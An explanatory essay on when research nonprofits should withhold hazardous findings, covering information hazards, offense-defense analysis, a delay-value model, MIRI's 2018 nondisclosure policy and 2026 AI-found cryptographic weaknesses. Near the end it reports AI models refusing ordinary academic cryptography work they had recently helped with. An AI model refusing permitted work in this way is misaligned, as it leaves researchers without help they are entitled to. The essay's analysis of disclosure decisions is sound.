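# Withholding Research for Safety Reasons at Nonprofit Organisations: Decisions, Oversight and Funder Access

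## What withholding means and why nonprofits are a special case

Withholding research for safety reasons means keeping a finding from the public because its spread might help someone cause serious harm. Governments do this with weapons research, some companies do it with work on artificial intelligence, and some nonprofit research organisations do it too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone decided to release them.

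Withholding research is odder for a charity than for an army or a firm, because a research charity exists to benefit people outside it and ordinarily does so by publishing. MIRI acknowledged in its *2018 Update* (2018) that people naturally assume a nonprofit does its good by regularly publishing new ideas. A charity that stops publishing has to explain how its work helps anyone, but can't point to the work itself.

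### Hazardous information and the words for hiding it

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, even when it is dangerous, such as a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe.

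Several of Bostrom's types matter for research. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in the general idea, which may be all that a capable developer needs. Sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that somebody will repeat it. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because someone who wants to do harm must search through a vast number of possible methods, and defenders narrow that search when they publish their worries. An organisation can often cut the dangerous details out of a paper and publish the rest, but if the idea itself is dangerous, even publishing the abstract is dangerous. Bostrom offered a vocabulary for these harms but did not try to settle how common or serious they are, or how they compare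 with the benefits of information.

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. That definition covers a great deal of science, so regulators have used a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". The 2024 US policy, as worded on the University of Maine's page *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, limited the category to work that people could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied, with a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A new policy replaced it in July 2026. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, the new policy prohibits federal funding for the life sciences research that poses the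 highest risks to society without matching benefits. Dual-use research overlaps with information hazards, which exist only because information can spread, but it also carries other risks, since a dangerous experiment can cause an accident even if nobody writes it up.

A withheld result is private if outsiders know that it exists but the organisation shares its content only with chosen people, and secret if outsiders do not know that it exists. Martin (1999) noted in *Suppressing Research Data* that organisations sometimes conceal even the fact that they have done a piece of research. Many examples become known only later, through leaks, admissions and freedom-of-information requests. The terms are not always used this way. In the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety, a project is secret when a written list names everyone who knows about it,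 and private when a looser group may know. For accountability, the more useful distinction is whether outsiders know that a result exists.

Each depth of withholding has its own weakness. Announcing that a result exists but keeping its contents private shows adversaries where to look, and Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Nobody knows how typical that is. As Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, noted in its summary of writing on information hazards, people can count the suppressions that failed but not the ones that worked. Keeping even the result's existence secret avoids drawing attention to it, but outsiders can't object to a decision they have never heard of.

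Secrets also get harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. Conjecture calculated that 30 people have a 74% chance of keeping a secret if each is 99% reliable, a 21% chance at 95%, and a 4% chance at 90%. Telling fewer people therefore makes a leak less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who might spot a mistake.

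### What publication does for a research charity

Publication serves five purposes for a research charity. It makes the work available to people who can use it. It exposes errors, because people with no stake in a result can test it. It lets other researchers build on the work instead of repeating it. It attracts staff, who can judge a possible employer by its papers, and it shows donors what their money funded.

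The traditional scientific case for openness is mostly that it lets researchers build on results and catch errors. As Martin put it, when earlier findings are unavailable, each generation has to start from scratch, and nobody can test or correct work they cannot see. The sociologist Robert Merton made common ownership of findings one of the classic norms of science. Martin doubted that this norm describes what scientists do, since Merton gave no evidence that they follow it. Ian Mitroff later studied working scientists and proposed secrecy as a counter-norm. A charity that withholds research is therefore not breaking a rule that everybody else keeps, but it still loses the benefits of having others build on its results and catch its errors.

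Keeping a result secret forfeits all five benefits. MIRI's own list of the drawbacks of nondisclosure is similar: more difficulty recruiting and assessing researchers, slower progress by others, less useful feedback from outside, and more difficulty raising money, because prospective donors would see less of the work. MIRI also included the social and logistical burden of keeping things private, and expected the combined drawbacks to be substantial. Sharing a private result with selected experts can recover part of the loss, especially some of the criticism, but the organisation then chooses who criticises its work.

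The losses also make one another worse. If no outsider catches an error, colleagues can go on building on it and donors can go on funding that work. One essay in Nonlinear's collection argues that secrecy makes staff more likely to settle technical disputes by internal politics. It also argues that the benefits of secrecy appear early while the harms build slowly, so people maintain it well after it has stopped helping. Corey Wood, who compiled the collection, advised some scepticism because the essay gives no examples. Martin observed that intelligence agencies' files contain many inaccuracies, arguably because the agencies collect and check the information in secret. He wondered whether other kinds of secrecy also give the people with access an inaccurate picture. If so, the staff of a closed research group would find it hard to notice.

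### Who can demand an explanation

Plenty of companies keep their research secret and do well. Florian Dorner, commenting in Nonlinear's collection, suggested that strong profit incentives explain why. Customers can judge a company's products, and investors its revenue, without seeing the research, so a secretive firm whose research leads nowhere will eventually run short of both customers and investors. But profit incentives reward sales, which can depend on hiding a danger. Tobacco companies, for example, kept some of their research into the hazards of smoking secret. Martin recounts that in 1994 an anonymous source sent the medical researcher Stanton Glantz thousands of pages of confidential memoranda from Brown & Williamson and its parent company.

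Government secrecy is governed by written rules. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), only an authorised official may classify information, and only if the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The official must also record a reason and set a date or event at which the classification ends. The default period is ten years and the usual limit is 25, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, it stays unclassified. The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Insiders who think a classification is improper may challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel, and the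 order protects them against retribution.

Declassification appeals are slow. ISOO, the office that oversees US classification, reported in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. It also confirmed that the order still applies and that the panel's declassification rulings bind the whole government. Legislators provide another check, but an incomplete one. Martin (1999) described a US defence "black budget" of many billions of dollars that was kept secret even from them.

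A nonprofit that withholds a result usually has no sales figures or classification order to support its decision. It answers to its board, its donors and a charity regulator. In *Secrecy and Transparency in Nonprofit Organizations*, Friedman and Wolcott (2018) argue that a board is responsible only to itself unless the government intervenes. They say a director who objects to the board's actions can properly tell only the Internal Revenue Service (the US tax authority) and the state's attorney general. Their paper is openly hostile to charity boards and concerns accounts and minutes, not hazardous science. But the lack of oversight they describe is worse for science, because directors, donors and regulators may all lack the training to assess a technical result even if they see it, and donors who cannot see the work have even less information to judge it by.

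Public money brings some outside rules. The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology places review, monitoring and reporting duties on researchers and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, as the law firm Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* explains. The policy does not prohibit purely computational biology unless an "entity of concern" takes part, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A charity that uses private donations to study AI can fall entirely outside the policy.

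Some people in philanthropy consider freedom from scrutiny an advantage. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Dark Side of Transparency*, a researcher who interviewed grantmakers and grantees reports that private deliberation lets foundations support controversial or risky projects and tolerate failures. The interviewees had an interest in that conclusion, and they were talking about grant decisions. A foundation that quietly backs a project can still find out if it fails, but may not if the grantee withholds its results. The article also notes that US foundations already disclose their assets, trustees, pay and grants in public tax returns, though these show only that money reached a research group, not whether the group found anything.

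### Safety and the other reasons for silence

An organisation may withhold research because it fears misuse, but it may also want to stay ahead of a competitor, avoid embarrassment over a mistake, or keep a promise of confidentiality to a partner. It may also have no results to publish. Outsiders see only that nothing was published, so they cannot tell which explanation applies.

The term "information hazard" does not separate them. Bostrom's typology includes pathogen sequences and bomb designs, but also competitiveness hazards, where a rival grows stronger by learning something, and embarrassment hazards. An organisation could therefore truthfully apply the label to a result that threatens only itself. Conjecture addressed this on paper by limiting its policy to information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) and expressly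 excluding public-relations and reputational hazards. The US government's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment draws a similar line. One important difference is that government insiders can appeal to a panel outside their own agency.

Safety may be only one of several motives for withholding research. MIRI gave it as a reason for nondisclosure, alongside speed and the freedom to concentrate, but its announcement doesn't make clear how much weight each carried. Martin lists less flattering motives for individual researchers, including hiding incompetence or fraud, getting to a discovery first, and protecting a favourite theory from awkward data. He wrote that ethical grounds for restricting data can be entirely proper but can also serve as an excuse. He also observed that technical information is often easier to publish than information that reflects badly on an organisation.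 For example, the US Atomic Energy Commission published a book in 1962 with extensive detail about nuclear weapons, while the US military was secretive about the health effects of weapons testing.

An outsider needs evidence to tell these cases apart, and the best evidence is the withheld result. If the organisation describes the danger instead, a description precise enough to convince a sceptic may itself be hazardous, particularly when the danger lies in the idea itself. A vague description will mainly convince people who already trust the organisation, and a group with no results could give the same one. A researcher's sincerity is also weak evidence, since they can honestly believe a finding is dangerous and be wrong.

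Outsiders can more easily examine how an organisation reaches its decisions. One that withholds research for safety reasons has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. Would the result help someone cause serious harm, and how soon would others find it anyway?
2. If nobody has made a decision yet, does the result go out or stay in?
3. Could the organisation get most of the benefit by releasing part of the result, or by releasing it to some people?
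4. Who may release it or hold it back, and who can overrule them?
5. Which outsiders examine the work or the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
6. What may donors see, and what can they conclude from it?
7. What do the law, the board's duties and the organisation's agreements with its staff require or forbid?
8. What date or event ends the secrecy?

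## Judging whether a result should be withheld

An organisation with a worrying result has to estimate what publishing it would change. Nearly any finding about a weakness could help somebody exploit it, so possible misuse isn't enough on its own to justify withholding the result. Publication may help defenders more than attackers, or attackers may be about to find the result themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the considerations on both sides in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which examines whether publishing research with harmful applications would, on balance, increase or reduce the harm.

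The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of science, such as economic growth. A finding could therefore make attacks somewhat worse and still deserve publication, so a charity that uses the framework has to weigh those benefits as well.

### Attackers, defenders and the fix

Publishing a result doesn't help an attacker who would have obtained it anyway, a situation Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers may discover the result themselves, get it from one another, or read it in another group's paper. They are less likely to discover it if only well-meaning laboratories have the expertise than if potential attackers are among the best in the world. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the strongest attacker. A government running a disinformation campaign may employ researchers who can reproduce a language model, but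 many smaller wrongdoers have neither the talent nor the computers.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and to ignore the common argument that withholding is pointless because another group will publish soon. Otherwise, ten groups could each publish because they expect the other nine to, even though all ten would have preferred that nobody publish. This approach works well for writing a field's norms but poorly for forecasting what one charity will achieve by withholding, because the charity can't stop other groups from publishing. If a competitor will publish in March, withholding only delays publication until then.

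An attacker who gets hold of a paper must also be able to use it, which may take money, equipment and know-how that the paper doesn't provide. The attackers who gain most from publication can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone includes even very capable attackers if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and people with hardly any skill if a researcher publishes a software flaw with working exploit code. Different parts of an AI paper can help different people. The idea helps strong groups that hadn't quite thought of it, the code helps weaker programmers, and the trained model helps anyone who couldn't afford to train one.

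Similar considerations apply to defenders. Large technology companies with many researchers may well find the result first, so publication adds little to what they know. Publication can also alert defenders to a danger. This is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses and the paper identifies one of them, but redundant if everybody can already see the only way to misuse the technology. Some knowledge also helps attackers more than defenders. The design of a detector can teach attackers how to evade it, and the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge can help them make a weapon without helping anyone protect against it.

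Defenders who understand a weakness still need a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to a system or a superficial change would remove it. They also ask whether defenders can detect an attack, whether detection is enough, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. The fix must then reach the people at risk. A website's owner can change its code for every user at once, but somebody has to replace physical locks door by door. Whether a fix exists and reaches people probably matters most, because without it defenders cannot act on what they learn from a paper.

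### Why software security is a poor guide

Software security has the best-known tradition of disclosure. Researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this tends to work. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers would probably have found many of them anyway. Publication therefore helps defenders much more than attackers.

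Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed that someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the building's master key. Blaze wrote that there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys, and owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. In computer security, publishing a flaw usually gets it fixed, but the locksmiths had good reason to expect that most of the locks would not be changed.

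In biology and nuclear physics, publishing a result can help attackers far more than defenders. Some viruses resist vaccination, as HIV has for decades, so publishing how to make a new one might not help anyone defend against it. If physicists had published their uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would each have been better able to destroy the other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own.

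Shevlane and Dafoe wrote because AI researchers had begun to borrow the argument for disclosing software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that produced plausible text, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Researchers who published similar models argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial publication was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the roughly one-month delay common for software flaws.

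That comparison assumes that something like a patch is coming. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can change overnight. Automatic detection is at best a partial answer, because it might require monitoring ordinary calls and tolerating false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

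Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded from such cases that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They called their analysis preliminary, and they compared examples rather than counting how often disclosure had helped or hurt. Their examples support the warning against copying the software rule better than they support the estimate for AI, because a few counterexamples can show that the rule isn't general but not how often publication reduces security.

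### Working out what a delay is worth

Withholding a result usually only delays when everyone gets it. The value of withholding depends on how long the delay lasts and what effects publication would have had during that time. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these factors combine.

Suppose that other people rediscover and publish the result at a rate of *r* = 0.5 a year, and that it leaks at a rate of *l* = 0.1 a year. If both rates are constant and independent, the secret ends at a combined rate of 0.6 a year, so on average it lasts

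1 / (*r* + *l*) = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 years, or about 20 months.

How long such secrets last would vary widely around the average. Half would end within 14 months, and about one in six would last more than three years.

Now suppose that public knowledge of the result would cause *h* = 4 units of harm a year and *b* = 1.5 units of benefit, and that secrecy costs *c* = 1 unit in all, through lost feedback, slower hiring and so on. The net gain from withholding is

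(*h* − *b*) / (*r* + *l*) − *c* = 2.5 / 0.6 − 1 ≈ 3.2 units.

Suppose instead that publication lets defenders respond, and that they cut the harm from 4 units a year to 1. Public knowledge now does more good than harm, so each month of delay is a loss:

(1 − 1.5) / 0.6 − 1 ≈ −1.8 units.

The organisation, the result and the chance of rediscovery are the same in both cases, so the answer changes only because defenders can use the information. Withholding is the wrong choice whenever publication does more good than harm, however long the secret would last. It can also be wrong when publication does more harm than good, if the delay is too short for its benefit to outweigh the downsides of withholding. With 4 units of harm a year, that happens if the secret would last less than about five months on average.

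| Assumption | Average delay | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20 months | 3.2 |
| Defenders cut the harm to 1 unit a year | 20 months | −1.8 |
| Other laboratories also withhold, so rediscovery falls to 0.2 a year | 40 months | 7.3 |
| Rediscovery starts at 0.5 a year and doubles every year | 12 months | 1.5 |
| Rediscovery is equally likely to run at 0.1 or 0.9 a year | 36 months | 6.5 |

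The third row shows that joint silence can be worth more than twice as much as silence by one group, which is the reason to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what the whole field should do. In the last row, the average rate of rediscovery is still 0.5 a year, but the average delay is much longer because the secrets that nobody else is close to finding last a very long time.

The formula sets the harm from a secret result at zero, which is wrong if an attacker rediscovers the result and tells nobody. The harm then begins while the organisation's silence keeps victims from learning that they need to defend themselves. At worst, if the attacker alone could cause all 4 units of harm and publication would have let defenders cut it to 1, each further year of silence adds 3 units of avoidable harm to the 1.5 units of lost benefit.

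It also assumes that defenders respond at once. Suppose that harm after publication is 4 units a year for six months, until a fix spreads, and 1 unit a year after that. The delay adds 1.5 units of harm compared with an immediate response. Withholding the result from everyone only postpones this extra harm, because defenders don't start work until the result comes out. If the organisation tells defenders six months before it tells the public, and nothing leaks, it can avoid the extra harm. This is the case for coordinated disclosure (telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public).

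Finally, an annual rate of harm works better for fraud than for catastrophe. If a single misuse of a pathogen could kill millions of people, the organisation has to estimate the probability of that event in each year that the result is public, and a small error in that estimate can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### HAWK and weakened AES, July 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, made two decisions about cryptography in 2026 that test the method. A nonprofit laboratory with the same findings would have faced a similar trade-off.

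On 28 July Anthropic published its first set of findings, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that a model called Claude Mythos Preview found mostly on its own. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message). NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a standard that would withstand quantum computers. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, but the larger versions remained impractical to attack. The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but it worked only on a weakened version that scrambles the data seven times instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on that version, but still completely impractical.

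HAWK is an easy case for publication. The harm was close to zero because nobody had deployed the scheme, so attackers had no targets. The benefit was large because NIST could solve the problem for everyone by leaving HAWK out of the standard. Withholding the result was riskier, since NIST might have adopted a scheme much weaker than it believed. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and coordinated a notice to NIST's public mailing list for the day of publication. The designers then confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

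The AES attack is a little harder to judge, because cryptographers study weakened ciphers partly to find techniques that might extend to the full cipher. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider all the methods a paper may lead to. By that standard, Anthropic's disclosure of how the two attacks were found mattered more than the attacks themselves. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and a model then found a weakness in it in 60 hours for about $100,000, with an operator who wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. This gave anyone with a comparable model a reason to try it on other targets.

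Defenders learned the same thing, and could start checking their own systems. Publication still looks right on balance, although the numbers aren't enough to prove it. Without publication, other AI companies would probably soon have noticed what their models could do, but most people who run encrypted systems would have had no warning. Anthropic also wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and that academia, government and industry would all need to help answer that.

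### Encryption in use, December 2026

The question became practical within months. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In its notice, the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

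Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

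This time a fix exists, but adoption is slow. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended, and less expert organisations will probably take longer. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt when they can. A new cipher cannot protect messages they have already recorded, so each month of delay leaves more messages exposed to later decryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat, but that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

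An engineer can replace a weak cipher without knowing why it is weak, but an attacker needs the method of attack. The companies and the government could therefore give defenders most of the benefit, and attackers little help, by issuing a warning without the method. This is a form of partial release. If the companies described the facts correctly, they were right to withhold the method at least until the most important systems have replaced the cipher.

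The warning itself revealed something about the attack. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details. Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key cryptography, was at risk. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred more from a close reading of the notice: that the attack ran on ordinary computers, and that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. If he was right, the public had a good idea of the target within about a day, but a wrong inference may have led some defenders to replace the wrong systems first. Naming the algorithms would have helped defenders set priorities, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

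Before the warning, outsiders had little evidence to judge by. In October, Birch remarked that cryptography was conspicuously absent from a large set of mathematics papers that OpenAI had released, but concluded that AI had not yet made progress where it mattered most. On 28 November, Cook (2026) gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that the laboratories were not withholding encryption breakthroughs. The companies acknowledged their findings a week later. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), they had been discussing the matter privately with the government since the summer.

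#### The reported request to pause

The companies' decision to withhold their methods caused less argument than a reported attempt to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The Times relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't establish exactly what the agency asked for.

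One reason VandeHei gives for a pause is that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. A pause would prevent such theft if it stopped the laboratory from making the discovery at all. Leaks, including theft, are a serious risk when a few companies hold results that interest intelligence services around the world.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing down discovery. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) calls responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and repair their systems. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open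 research and attempts to break it. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Goldwasser and the officials who feared theft disagree mainly about where an adversary would get the result. A pause would protect everyone if adversaries could get it only by stealing it, but would mostly delay the warning to defenders if adversaries could find it themselves. The two companies' separate discoveries give Goldwasser some support, but they are weak evidence about China because both companies have unusually strong models and haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. The exact discovery dates would help outsiders estimate the rate of rediscovery, but the companies are withholding those too.

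A pause would also harm people who had no part in the decision, so an organisation that considers only its own lost feedback and slower hiring will underestimate the effects of secrecy. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but reports that AI models had already begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic cryptography, including some work the same models would readily have helped with weeks earlier.

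Grubbs also fears that the restrictions could let the NSA stifle independent research, which he says it has tried to do at various times over the past half-century. This long-running dispute led in 1981 to a voluntary scheme for reviewing cryptography papers before publication. The agency has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that only it knew about would help it break codes. But in December it urged everyone to replace the systems that contain the weaknesses, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to keep exploiting them.

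### How far to trust the estimate

Researchers usually estimate the danger of their own results, and they may be bad at it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of image generation, which later proved useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. They also recall that some people thought GPT-2 harmless for disinformation because its output was hard to direct, but later research soon began to make this easier. MIRI similarly argues that researchers can't reliably foresee AI capabilities.

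Authors also want to publish. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a model, he wrote that such models did carry dangers, but that the dangers were a reason for openness. He may have learned more in between. But when someone reaches the same conclusion from opposite premises, a colleague should ask whether the conclusion depends on the premises at all.

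Judging the whole family of methods, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, partly corrects this short-sightedness. But almost any good result belongs to some family that could become dangerous, so an organisation that always followed this advice would publish almost nothing. A more practical safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the paper make a separate estimate before hearing the authors' view.

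Estimates of the rate at which others would rediscover an unpublished result are uncertain, whoever supplies them, because nobody can observe that rate and the past can be a poor guide to it. Two years of expert review had suggested that any weakness in HAWK was very hard to find, but a model then found one in 60 hours. When discovery tools improve this quickly, an estimate based on how long human researchers took will overstate how long a result would stay secret.

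An organisation that refuses to make an estimate must still decide whether to publish, and will rely on unwritten assumptions. Rough numbers can at least show which disagreements matter. In the base case, withholding remains worthwhile unless the harm falls below 2.1 units a year. Colleagues who disagree about whether the harm is 4 or 6 units therefore don't need to settle this, but they do need to find out whether defenders could halve the harm. If the plausible range includes some values that favour publishing and others that favour withholding, the organisation knows that its decision is a guess and can set an early date to review it. It can also record its forecasts and later compare them with what happened, including how long rediscovery took.

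The most difficult of the three problems is that secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Anthropic's AES attack was too slow to run, so the company had to check it by analysis. Two of its researchers, who weren't specialists in cryptography, took nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Once it was published, any cryptographer could look for a mistake. Only a small group can check the December findings that way. The public has to rely on the word of the two companies, supported by US agencies, British officials and the head of Cloudflare. A small charity with an equally alarming result couldn't count on so many others to vouch for it.

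Some results can be checked without revealing much about them. The HAWK attack ran from start to finish, so anyone could test it by seeing whether it recovered a key. In principle, an outsider could choose a fresh key, ask the organisation to recover it, and learn that an attack works without learning how. This wouldn't help with an attack that is too slow to run, or with most findings in biology, where the demonstration may be more dangerous than the paper. It also wouldn't show how much harm the attack would do, which depends on who uses the cipher and how quickly they can replace it. The people who run systems that use the cipher often know more about this than the discoverers do, and the organisation can ask them without revealing the method.

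## Choosing between publishing by default and withholding by default

Estimating the harm, benefit and chance of rediscovery for a single result can take days. A research group has far more ideas than it could assess this way, and its staff mention many of them to outside colleagues or on internet forums long before anyone writes a paper. The group therefore needs a default rule for what happens to a result when nobody has decided what to do with it.

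The default determines who has to act. A researcher who worries about a result has to speak up before the paper goes out if the group publishes by default, while one who wants to share a result has to argue for its release if the group withholds by default. Busy people often do neither, so two groups could agree about every result they discussed and still publish very different amounts.

The usual argument for withholding when in doubt is that a group can release withheld research later but can't take back a published paper. Waiting also does some permanent harm, because other researchers go without the results in the meantime, and if the people who did the work leave, nobody may be able to write it up.

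### Why MIRI closed its research

MIRI worried about dangerous results well before it changed its default. MIRI board member Anna Salamon recalled that staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a theory of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, wasn't dangerous before they released it. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced a new default, under which staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings, and called the decision the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research.

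MIRI most wanted to protect a programme it had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the process of many small adjustments by which today's AI systems learn. They wanted a method that would be transparent and controllable from the start. They called the aim of this work, and of their older theoretical research, "deconfusion", which meant getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

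MIRI adopted the new default partly to work faster. Its leaders thought that advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, didn't know how long they had, and wanted their researchers to spend their time on research instead of explaining and defending it. They also thought that privacy helped people concentrate, as some start-up founders say, but didn't consider this a major reason on its own.

MIRI also thought that outsiders would lose little. Nate Soares, then its executive director, compared its unfinished ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many facts about electricity and magnetism but could explain them only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense those pages into a few equations. Machine learning engineers weren't using MIRI's published theories, and Soares kept meeting people who had read the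 papers and misunderstood why MIRI had done the work.

The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, that unfinished work should be published. Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notebooks private until they had been distilled, he would have needed someone of Maxwell's ability on his own staff. MIRI was willing to share unfinished ideas with a like-minded project that took security seriously, but the project would have had to ask.

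A further reason was that researchers thought more freely in private. MIRI reported that its staff shied away from ideas when they hadn't had time to consider whether those ideas might help somebody build more powerful AI. Staff said their discussions ranged more widely at retreats where everybody understood that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new default, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues without first considering its danger, which they now had to do only before making it public. MIRI found this helpful even when the worry later looked silly. A commenter on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post that linked to the announcement, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing in public how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea.

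The evidence for this benefit is what staff said about their own thinking, and the retreats were unusual in ways other than secrecy. MIRI (2020) later observed that small research retreats in general seem to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length, so a retreat without secrecy might have helped nearly as much.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

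The remaining reason was that a discovery about making AI safe might also make AI more powerful. MIRI explained this by contrasting two pieces of mathematics.

MIRI wrote that if its discoveries were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible. Interval arithmetic is a way to keep track of rounding errors. Ordinary software gives the square root of 2 as a single number that is slightly wrong. With interval arithmetic, the computer uses lower and upper limits on the input to calculate limits on the answer. For example, the square root of a number between 1.99 and 2.01 lies between 1.410 and 1.418. The user knows how large the error can be, but the calculation is no faster. Similar discoveries about AI would make it more trustworthy without making it more capable.

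Probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though probability theory can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. A similar discovery could look harmless for years and then lead somebody to more powerful AI. MIRI wrote that it was much less clear whether spreading such a discovery would do good. Because it couldn't tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, it decided to be conservative about releases and to accept delays that might be very long.

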